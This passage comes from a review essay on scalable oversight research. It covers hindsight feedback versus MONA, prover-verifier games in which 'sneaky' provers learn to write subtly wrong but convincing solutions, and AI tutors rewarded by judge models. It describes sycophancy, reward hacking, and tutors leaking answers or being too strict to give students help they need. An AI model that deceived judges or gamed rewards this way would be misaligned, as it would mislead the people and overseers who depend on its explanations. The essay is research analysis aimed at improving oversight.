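With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 1, this limit falls from 5.3 for five steps to 0.7 for 24. Liang and colleagues use it to show that long hindsight comes close to perfect feedback, but it also shows how short hindsight can mislead. After one simulated year, the buyer with the confident explanation would still be paying $1,432 a month and might be content, because her payment rises only after the second year.

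The judge must also see the relevant facts. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome confirmed only that it had adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues call this a failure of *partial hindsight*, which covers only some of the facts. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, in which the customer learns everything. This aligned satisfaction with true utility, but few real judges will have that much information.

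### What the dispute turns on

The DeepMind researchers see RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which is a one-step hack, but argue from the test with the frozen model that hindsight encourages multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to rely on foresight and reduce one-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help judges evaluate AI output. Liang and colleagues don't discuss MONA, but their objection to foresight applies directly to it.

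The two sets of experiments are compatible, because they differ in how well the outcome measured what people wanted. In the shop, the outcome measured the goal itself, a suitable and cheap purchase. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately rewarded agreement with biased decisions, so including the outcome in the score also rewarded the bias. For mortgages, the result could depend on which outcome is scored. If it is the buyer's opinion after three years, she should know by then that the promise about refinancing was false. But if it is whether she ever missed a payment, the assistant could achieve a perfect record by frightening every buyer out of borrowing.

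They disagree more directly about better simulators. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, because the feedback will have a firmer basis. The DeepMind researchers warn that letting an agent act out its whole plan in a perfect simulator would recreate the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, including the one to find plans that nobody understands. Liang's point matters more for an adviser who has one conversation about a checkable fact, while the DeepMind warning matters more for an agent that can pursue a long plan and whose results people can't easily assess. RLHS also relies on a simulated customer with fixed habits, as the loan test relied on a frozen model, so a more capable adviser might learn to steer her towards purchases that look good in the simulation.

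### Follow-up work

The judge in the grid experiment had perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour, and Heath tried replacing it with one that had to learn. One classifier estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it would lead to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. The result is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe, because an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The judge also learned from examples of the hack, although MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to be able to recognise the hack.

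*Future-as-Label* (2026) also favors rewards based on real outcomes, but for forecasts instead of advice. It trains a model to predict events that have already taken place, using only information from before a cutoff date, and computes the reward from what happened. The paper criticizes judge models for reassessing the same information the forecaster had, so that their biases can pass into the reward. A known outcome adds new information. The forecast also can't influence an event that is already over, which gives the same protection as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle without erasing any answers. However, the method needs questions with a definite result, and whether an explanation was clear seldom has one.

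Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see MONA tested in realistic settings. The team had begun with more complex tasks, but language models at the time were too bad at long tasks for ordinary multi-step training to work. Filan suggested an experiment with Go that would need fewer resources. A program would learn from the approval of a judge that plays like a strong amateur, and its eventual strength would show how far a MONA agent can surpass its judge. Lindner expects the agent could surpass the judge considerably, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves.

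## Prover-verifier games: explanations scored by a small model and read by people

Under MONA, a single persuasive explanation can still fool the judge. Prover-verifier games address this by training the judge on explanations written to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such a game at OpenAI to make a large language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems easier to check. The explainer is the large model, which they call the *prover*. The judge is a much smaller language model, the *verifier*. The listeners are people who take no part in the training and read the solutions only afterwards.

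A small model can read far more solutions than people can. It is also weaker than the prover, just as people may one day be weaker than the systems whose work they have to check.

### Completeness and soundness

Prover-verifier games are based on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) turned this into a game for neural networks, at first for yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues drop the questioning. Their prover writes one solution, and the verifier gives it a score *v* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.

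They call a prover *checkable* by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- *Soundness*: for every problem, if any prover of the same model family writes an incorrect solution, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete if the prover is always right, and one that rejects everything is sound. When both conditions hold, the verifier's approval can be trusted. Real models only approximate them, so the researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that recognises most correct solutions and resists the attacks they try.

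One model plays two kinds of prover, and the prompt tells it which to be. As the *helpful* prover, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Let *q* be 1 if a solution fits the assigned role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must then follow two rules:

- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't, whatever the verifier's scores.
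- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

In the theory, the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then finds its best reply. If the verifier would accept even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover can use it, so the best verifier must reject them all. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium, with neither side able to gain by changing, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions and relies on a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly. The theorem describes what training aims at, but a small model can't classify perfectly, and nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium.

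### One round on a school problem

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) illustrates the method with a problem about the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, and she is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. Shawna is therefore 9, and her father is 45.

A round of training runs as follows:

1. The verifier starts afresh from its original state and reads pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, to the same problem. Training pushes the correct one's score above the other's. A program decides which is correct by comparing the final answers with a known answer.
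2. The prover, also starting afresh, receives other problems, including the one about Shawna's father. It writes a batch of solutions in each role.
3. The verifier scores them, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score.
4. A solution with a below-average score earns −1. Otherwise, it earns its score if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The trained prover then writes solutions to the verifier's problems, and these join the verifier's training data for the next round.

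The table applies step 4 to four solutions. The scores are invented, but both wrong answers come from OpenAI's examples of sneaky solutions. For simplicity, the prover writes the same batch in both roles.

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| "45", with no steps | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
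| 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write out its steps, because a correct answer that doesn't convince the verifier earns no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one. The researchers deliberately broke the first of the theoretical rules with this reward scheme, because putting convincingness first worked better in practice.

The sneaky prover learns to confuse the two multipliers, which is a subtler mistake than getting 5 × 9 wrong. A reader can catch the bad multiplication without looking at the problem, but "3 × 5 = 15" is true, so the reader has to compare it with the problem to see that it is the wrong calculation. In the next round, the verifier trains on tricks like this one, and the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's examples follow this order, with the answer of 36 coming from round 1 and the answer of 75 from round 3.

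### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

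Training against the verifier reversed this. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, and by the end they did as well as they had on solutions from before the training. They had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, since they saw equal numbers of each and so can't have improved simply by accepting more solutions.

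The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a prover trained on correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*, where legibility is how easy a solution is to follow and check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the tax depends on the comparison. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The time limit also matters, because they set it so that people might not be able to read everything, whereas a home buyer can spend an evening studying a mortgage offer.

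### How small the verifier should be

In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. Results were similar for verifiers trained with up to about a sixtieth as much, but did not hold for the smallest and largest verifiers.

When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover wrote at length about defining useful concepts, then answered 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They also acknowledge that better training settings might have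 fixed the problems in either case.

Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's budget, no sneaky prover managed to fool a verifier from after the first round within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks worked until the fifth round. These tests show that the verifiers resisted particular attacks, which is a much weaker result than soundness against every possible prover.

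A verifier might also learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of whether the solution is right. The researchers suspect this happened when they tried a reward that followed the theory more closely, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit the prover's role. The verifier did not become consistently harder to fool from round to round, and even a tiny classifier could tell the helpful and sneaky provers' solutions apart throughout training. If the verifier relied on the same clues, it had little need to look for errors. Similarly, if every dishonest explanation a mortgage adviser had seen opened with a compliment, he would learn to distrust compliments and might accept a dishonest explanation without one.

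### When convincing the verifier is all that counts

Kirchner and colleagues also removed the two roles and rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone, as is usual when a judge model gives the score. This comparison shows how much the known answers contribute. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct. It had learned to get high scores from the verifier with wrong solutions, as models often do when developers train them too hard against an imperfect reward model.

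Even so, after the verifier was trained on these failures, the next prover generally took longer to go wrong. With some of the larger verifiers, the prover eventually got through the full 8,000 steps without going wrong. But people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions over three rounds. A judge can therefore become harder to fool without the explanations becoming clearer to readers.

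### What convinces the small model also convinces people

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for the contractors to check as it learned to write solutions the verifier scored highly, even though the contractors never influenced its reward. As the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for the verifier to catch, the contractors caught fewer of them too. Both results surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

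GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions suggest why. Over the rounds, it rated the average passage as more valid, but the worst passage in each solution stayed very poor. The flaws had become subtler and more localised. In one late example, the sneaky prover has to calculate how much paint covers 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it includes the cost of four gallons instead of three. Not every late error was this subtle, and another solution treats November as having 11 days.

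The evidence for the sneaky solutions is much weaker than for the helpful ones. It comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have made the contractors better at finding errors, so it can't explain why they got worse, but fatigue could. They still labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly. The test of rewarding convincingness alone relied on the same pilot, so its finding that people did not improve is equally uncertain.

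If the result holds, it limits how well a separate judge can protect the listener. A small model is a useful stand-in for people because similar things help or mislead both, so it can't be relied on to catch explanations that would mislead people. If the mortgage assistant's invented clause fools both the judge model and the buyer, replacing her ratings with the model's scores does not protect her.

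A verifier's weaknesses do less harm to the listener when people don't share them, because the results are easy to notice. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the researchers did not retrain a small verifier, and a maths model learned to satisfy it with a single bracket or a page of gibberish, neither of which a reader would accept as a solution.

A by-product of the game is a sneaky prover that is skilled at deception. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to train models that find flaws in other models' work. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, warn that training a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier could lead it to manipulate people as well. The pilot study is flawed, but its results also suggest that this could happen.

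### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner's prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. The researchers suspected that this accounted for some of the lost accuracy, and proposed having one model find the answer and another rewrite its working to be readable. They also worried that training a model to make its working look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

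Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. ("Decoupled" here refers to separating solving from explaining and has nothing to do with decoupled approval.) They first train a *solver* for correctness alone and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's working as a clear solution. Unlike the translator in Armstrong's exam, which reworded questions, this one writes the explanation itself. It also has two roles:

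- The *faithful* translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and convince the verifier.
- The *sneaky* translator sees the correct answer and must convince the verifier of a different one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the faithful translator 56.9 per cent. A single prover trained on a version of Kirchner's game scored 22.3 per cent. All three started from the same model, which scored 9.6 per cent before training.

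The translator's accuracy is weak evidence of how good its explanations are. Its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8 per cent of the time, so it could hardly have scored much lower than the solver. The 22.3 per cent is also a poor measure of the legibility tax in general. Kim and Lee used much weaker models than OpenAI's, changed the training algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and stopped after the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They add that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

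Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the step that adds the two numbers. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. A reader who has lost sight of the question could easily prefer the wrong version, since its answer appears in the working.

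Before training, the faithful translator had included the addition, along with a lot of padding. We can't tell from one example how often such gaps occur, but it shows that a short, orderly text can be harder to check than a long one.

Kim and Lee point out another difficulty with their theoretical game. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to win acceptance for something false. This would happen often with a solver that is wrong 43 per cent of the time. The reward they actually use is meant to prevent it by turning a high verifier score into a penalty when the solver is wrong.

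The paper's choice of numbers partly undoes this. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and their scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With four scores, the highest possible is √3, or about 1.7, so a convincing version loses at most 1.7, while a version with a below-average score always loses 2. Even when the solver is wrong, the translator therefore does better with a version that the verifier finds more convincing than average, though it does best if the version is only slightly more convincing.

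### Where the correct answers come from

Both designs depend on *ground truth*, meaning answers known to be correct regardless of what any judge thinks. Kirchner and colleagues use it to train the verifier and to decide whether each solution fits the prover's role. Kim and Lee also use it to train the solver and to determine which answer the sneaky translator should avoid. Without known answers, a developer could ask another judge which solutions are correct, but then both prover and verifier would learn that judge's mistakes.

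Some claims about a mortgage can be checked. A program can calculate both monthly payments, and the penalty is in the contract. A verifier trained on such facts could learn to catch the false promise of free refinancing, if it could read the contract. But there are no correct answers to train it on for whether the loan suits the buyer or how much weight a warning deserves.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on problems with known answers will also write clear solutions to problems without them, but they couldn't test this because they trained on only one kind of problem. They also suggest substitutes for known answers, such as whether a model's solutions agree with one another or how convincing they are. Their own test of convincingness alone is a reason to be cautious about using it as a substitute.

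Even known answers cover only the last line of a solution. The program that grades Shawna's problem checks for 45 and ignores the steps, so a solution can pass with two mistakes that cancel out, or with a missing step like the one in the library problem. The verifier may give such solutions a lower score, but it is trained to predict the grade, which doesn't depend on these flaws. A checkable solution also doesn't have to reflect how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues regard that as a separate property, and they argue that when the stakes are high, being able to verify a result matters more than understanding how a model reached it.

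### Harder problems and real readers

School arithmetic is an easy test because its solutions are short and fairly standard. Hammond and Adam-Day tried several versions of the game on a harder task, checking whether a Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which could ask questions as in a classical interactive proof. In the best versions, the verifier's accuracy was around 11 per cent higher than that of a verifier trained alone. This supports using provers to help a weaker model judge code, but no people read the exchanges.

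Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared people with judge models on harder mathematics, though the solutions came from models that had not played a prover-verifier game. They showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students judged 83.6 per cent correctly from the answer alone and 80.9 per cent with an explanation. Judge models that had to respond at once judged 55.0 per cent correctly without an explanation and 84.8 per cent with one. The size of this improvement is partly due to the researchers selecting problems on which these models were right about as often as wrong without an explanation. When the models could reason first, they reached 85.0 per cent without any explanation.

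An explanation can therefore greatly help a judge model without helping a person who could work out the answer anyway. This doesn't contradict Kirchner's result, because the contractors had 45 seconds and were told not to solve the problems themselves. But it suggests that whether an explanation that helps a small model also helps people depends on how capable those people are and how much time they have.

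Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through the usual stages of training and found that training on preferences between responses tended to make wrong answers harder for judge models to catch. For one model's answers to school arithmetic problems, the judges were most easily misled when they had already misjudged a wrong answer without seeing its explanation. In these cases, they corrected their mistake after reading the explanation 71.7 per cent of the time before preference training and 60.2 per cent afterwards. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes clues to errors.

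The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with an extra reward if a smaller model could continue its reasoning to the correct answer. They cut the reasoning off at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems was 77.0 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for training on correctness alone. On problems from a harder competition, it was 14.8 per cent compared with 11.6.

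The smaller model here is a listener taking an exam, much as in Armstrong's proposal, and the setup has no sneaky role to teach it suspicion. The reward requires known answers, and the explaining model could earn it by stating the answer early, as the AI tutors did when they gave solutions away. The work shows that useful reasoning and accuracy can improve together, but doesn't measure whether anyone could spot an error.

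*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a similar measure to compare 12 existing models. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for how much its partial reasoning helped weaker models, although another of the most accurate ranked first. In mathematics, weak models were better at judging reasoning that scored well on this measure, but in graduate-level science that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers think the weak models lacked the facts they needed, which clear reasoning can't supply. A verifier without the mortgage contract would have the same problem, however clearly the assistant wrote.

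In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue mathematically that if only the final answer earns reward, the text before it can move any distance from ordinary language without affecting the reward. This fits the unintelligible solutions that Kirchner's first prover wrote. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift always limits the reward a model can reach.

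That proof says less about readability than it seems to. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average, over problems, of

Σ *P*(text) × log [*P*(text) / π(text)],

where *P* is the probability that people would write a given text, including its final answer, and π is the probability that the model would. People sometimes write wrong answers. A model that never does gives those texts a probability of zero, so its drift is infinite even if every sentence it writes is perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, and they don't establish how quickly the cost grows in practice. Their stronger point concerns problems that people usually get wrong. If a model reaches the right answer there while still writing what people would write, its text no longer supports its conclusion, and a translator would have to supply reasoning that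 its readers have never seen before.

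## AI tutors scored by teaching experts and judge models

A good tutor improves what a student can do alone, but students are often poor judges of this and may prefer a tutor who simply tells them the answer. Developers of AI tutors therefore often use experienced teachers, or judge models that apply teachers' criteria, to score the lessons. In the prover-verifier games, a program could compare each solution with a known answer, but there is no such answer for good teaching, so the scores depend much more on the judge's opinion. Researchers have rarely compared that opinion with what people learned.

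### Learners and teachers rate the same conversations

Google tried both kinds of judge while developing its LearnLM tutoring models. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, compared an early version, LearnLM-Tutor, with Gemini 1.0 instructed to act as a tutor. They had adapted LearnLM-Tutor from Gemini 1.0, a general-purpose model. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison between the judges is still useful.

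Each learner picked an academic video, on a subject such as biology or public speaking, discussed it with one of the tutors for 45 minutes, and then answered seven questions about the tutor. Gemini had 33 learners and LearnLM-Tutor had 27. LearnLM-Tutor received higher ratings on most questions, but the only statistically significant difference was that its learners felt more confident that they could independently apply what they had learned. Nobody tested whether they could. With groups this small, only a large difference would have been detectable.

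Teaching experts then rated the same conversations. For each tutor message, they decided which of nine teaching moves, such as identifying a mistake or speaking encouragingly, were called for and whether the tutor had made them. They found LearnLM-Tutor significantly better at engaging the learner, so learners and experts broadly agreed on which tutor was better.

The experts also tended to rate LearnLM-Tutor lower for encouragement and for noticing successes, and higher for noticing mistakes, though none of these differences was significant. Jurenka and colleagues suggest that it may have been less encouraging because it wrote shorter messages or because, unlike Gemini, it had not gone through reinforcement learning on users' preferences. In the second case, Gemini's extra encouragement came from training on what users like. They had also tried to make LearnLM-Tutor less sycophantic, which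 may have led it to leave out some deserved praise.

The experts' ratings were not independent of the learner's reactions. They read her replies along with the tutor's messages, so if she wrote that she finally understood, they had a reason to think the explanation had worked, whether or not she could pass a test. This is the relay route, and it is hard to close in tutoring because experts could not judge the lesson without her replies. Whether a hint is good depends on what she has just said. An expert could score each message before reading the reply to it, which would put him in the position of MONA's judge, but he would still know her earlier reactions.

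### Teaching experts in the learner's seat

Google's next report, *LearnLM* (2024), describes a much larger evaluation. Unusually, the people who played the learners were teaching experts, like the people who read the transcripts. Everyone in both groups had an advanced degree and at least two years of tutoring experience, so any difference between the groups' opinions is more likely to come from taking part in the lesson than from knowing more about teaching.

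The researchers wrote 49 scenarios, each specifying a subject, a goal and a type of learner. A role-player acted out a scenario with LearnLM and a rival model, in either order, without knowing which was which. About three experts then compared each pair of transcripts.

These readers preferred LearnLM to all three rivals. The average strength of their preference was 31 per cent over GPT-4o, 13 per cent over Gemini 1.5 Pro (the model on which Google had based this version of LearnLM) and 11 per cent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and the other two. Some of the difference between the groups may be because the role-players' results were less precise, since each pair of conversations had only one role-player but about three readers.

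The role-players' comments suggest that listeners and judges also pay attention to different things. The researchers sorted 203 of the role-players' explanations by theme. Among role-players who preferred LearnLM, 33 per cent mentioned how far a tutor challenged the learner and 34 per cent whether it gave answers away. Among those who preferred a rival, the figures were 16 and 19 per cent, while clarity, the amount of information and the style of conversation came up slightly more often. One role-player found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", and another complained that it held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

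The warmer role-players found a tutor, the more willing they were to use it again, even after the researchers accounted for the tutor's perceived competence. A developer who trained a tutor on learners' willingness to return would probably reward warmth even when it didn't make the tutor seem more competent.

LearnLM's reward came from a model trained to predict raters' judgements of how well responses followed teaching instructions, such as not revealing the answer. Training with this reward worked significantly better than only imitating examples of good tutoring. But the raters used criteria much like those of the experts who later read the transcripts, so the experts' approval partly confirms that LearnLM learned what its training rewarded. *LearnLM* says it is unclear how well such ratings translate into better learning.

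### A school trial with a tutor checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. Each chat went at random to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

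| Help received | Same question right on second try | At least one question right after the help | First question of next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column, which covers the next unit, is the most informative, because telling a student the answer to one question doesn't help her with a new topic. In that respect the next unit is somewhat like Armstrong's surprise exam. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was really better at 93.6 per cent, which is encouraging, but there may still be no difference. Its advantage over hints is far more certain.

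The experts had earlier preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the trial doesn't show whether they were right. Testing that would require comparing students taught by each model, and the only AI tutor in the trial was LearnLM, which never taught alone.

The supervisors' corrections suggest that the transcript readers undervalued pacing. The supervisors sent 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's drafts with at most two characters changed, often to remove an emoji, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But 44.3 per cent of their edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the student. LearnLM's drafts kept including questions about a student's reasoning when she had the answer and wanted to move on. All five tutors interviewed praised LearnLM's questions but also described this problem. Experts who read a finished transcript can miss it because they don't have to keep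 a bored teenager in the conversation.

A year earlier, Jurenka and colleagues had heard the same complaint about LearnLM-Tutor, that unnecessary questions slowed people down and frustrated them. In response, they made the model guide learners to answers less often, and experts then rated it worse at not giving answers away too quickly. In this case, the learners' irritation may have been better evidence about the teaching than the experts' ratings.

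### Feeling taught and being taught

Learners' impressions can still be misleading. In a survey of 27 students at the end of the school trial, those who had chatted with a tutor rated its helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and those who had received hints gave 3.6. But tutoring had raised the success rate on the second try at a question by more than 25 percentage points. A developer who had only these ratings would have had little evidence that tutoring worked better, though the survey is too small to prove that students overlooked the benefit.

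Students sometimes prefer the method that teaches them less. Deslauriers and colleagues showed this in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), a study of introductory university physics that didn't involve AI. They randomly assigned students either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class where students worked on problems themselves, with identical content and handouts. The students who worked on problems did better on a test afterwards but felt they had learned less. Struggling with a problem is uncomfortable, and students can easily mistake that discomfort for a failure to learn. If an AI tutor were rewarded for students' sense of having learned, training would push it towards giving smooth lectures instead of having students work on problems.

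Engagement, which the experts noticed most in LearnLM-Tutor, is also an unreliable sign of learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors based on language models, cites Ruffle&Riley, which engaged students more than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning. An expert who correctly scored its transcripts as engaging could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much students learned.

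### A reward that combines a student's success with judges' verdicts

One response is to include the student's success in the tutor's reward and use judges to rule out the wrong ways of achieving it. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, David Dinucu-Jianu and his colleagues at ETH Zurich and other institutions trained a small language model to tutor another language model in mathematics. The tutor leaked answers when nothing penalised it, which was the starting point for a design of this kind.

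The tutor and the simulated student exchange up to 16 messages about a problem that the student usually gets wrong. The student then answers the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is *r*_sol. Judge models read the whole conversation, and each accepts or rejects the teaching. If they all accept it, *r*_ped is 1. If even one rejects it, *r*_ped is 0. The reward is

*r* = *r*_sol − λ(1 − *r*_ped),

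where λ, which is zero or more, sets the size of the penalty for a rejection.

Suppose a student answers correctly every time when told the solution, but the judges reject the conversation. When given hints, she answers correctly 40 per cent of the time and every judge accepts. With λ at 0.5, telling earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and hinting earns 0.4, so training favours telling. With λ at 0.75, telling earns only 0.25, so training favours hinting. Once λ reaches 1, no rejected conversation can earn more than an accepted one, because *r*_sol is at most 1. The researchers also tried a stricter version in which a rejected conversation earns −λ however well the student does.

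Using several judges was meant to stop the tutor from adapting to the peculiarities of one, but all the judges were the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It ran twice with each of two instructions, one about giving away the solution and one about helpful teaching. The two instructions make it look for two kinds of fault, and running it twice makes a lucky verdict less likely. Neither does much about errors that the model makes consistently. If four judges each approve a certain bad lesson half the time, independently, all four will approve it only one time in 16. If they always err together, the lesson passes half the time, as it would with one judge.

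Requiring unanimity also increases the number of good lessons rejected. If four independent judges each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good lessons, together they reject 34 per cent of them.

The tutor and its judge came from the same family of models, which makes them more likely to miss the same mistakes. For the final tests, the researchers therefore used a model from another family, Gemma3-27B, to count the leaked solutions. The table shows some of the results on 500 problems held out of training.

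| Tutor | Rise in the student's success, in percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 (no penalty) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Even a moderate penalty removed most of the leaks while reducing the student's success only a little. Each further reduction in leaks tended to lower success more. The trend isn't smooth, since the tutors trained with λ at 1 and 1.25 leaked more than the one at 0.75. Tutors with low penalties could also leave the student almost nothing to do, for example by asking "2+3=?" at the last step.

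The researchers describe this as a trade-off between helping the student solve the problem and teaching well. But some of the trade-off comes from how they measured success, because they counted a leaked solution as an improvement. The low figure for the tutor rewarded only by the judges therefore doesn't prove that it taught worse than the untrained tutor, which gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of its lessons. Macina's later exam avoids counting leaked solutions as improvements.

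The ETH researchers also tested a version of LearnLM, which scored highest for teaching quality when rated by a separate model trained for that purpose. It leaked the solution in 0.9 per cent of conversations but raised the student's success by only 4.3 points. The researchers suspect that LearnLM avoids leaks so strictly that it withholds direct help from students who need it. This fits the role-player's complaint that it was too reluctant to give answers, and the fact that the school tutors had to step in when students lost patience.

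### Tutors rewarded for satisfying a rubric

Some tutors from 2026 have no test of the student in their reward. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, have a judge model read each complete lesson and mark it on eight points:

- whether the tutor was accurate,
- whether it avoided giving away the answer,
- whether it completed the lesson,
- whether it kept the amount of information manageable,
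- whether it guided the student with questions,
- whether it made the student think about his own thinking (metacognition),
- whether it adapted to him,
- whether it supported him emotionally.

An unfinished lesson gets nothing on any point. Otherwise all eight count equally, so accuracy matters no more than emotional support.

Unlike a human expert, the judge model has a record of which pieces of knowledge the simulated student has mastered, separate from what the student says. It can use this record to decide whether the teaching suited the student, so the student's reactions have less influence on its judgment. If the student thanks the tutor warmly but the record shows that he still can't do the problem, the judge can discount the thanks. But the record is only as good as the simulator's rule for updating it, and a real student has no such record.

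Chang and colleagues round the marks on each point to one of five levels, so a slightly better rating from the judge usually doesn't raise the tutor's mark. But to keep any single aim from dominating the training, they then rescale the marks for each point separately within each group of lessons on the same problem. Suppose that eight lessons on a problem all took equally long, and that seven score 0.9 for emotional support and one scores 0.7. After rescaling, the lowest mark is about 2.6 standard deviations below average. A score of 0.1 would end up just as far below, because rescaling removes the size of the gap. A slightly cooler tone can therefore count against a lesson as much as a serious error.

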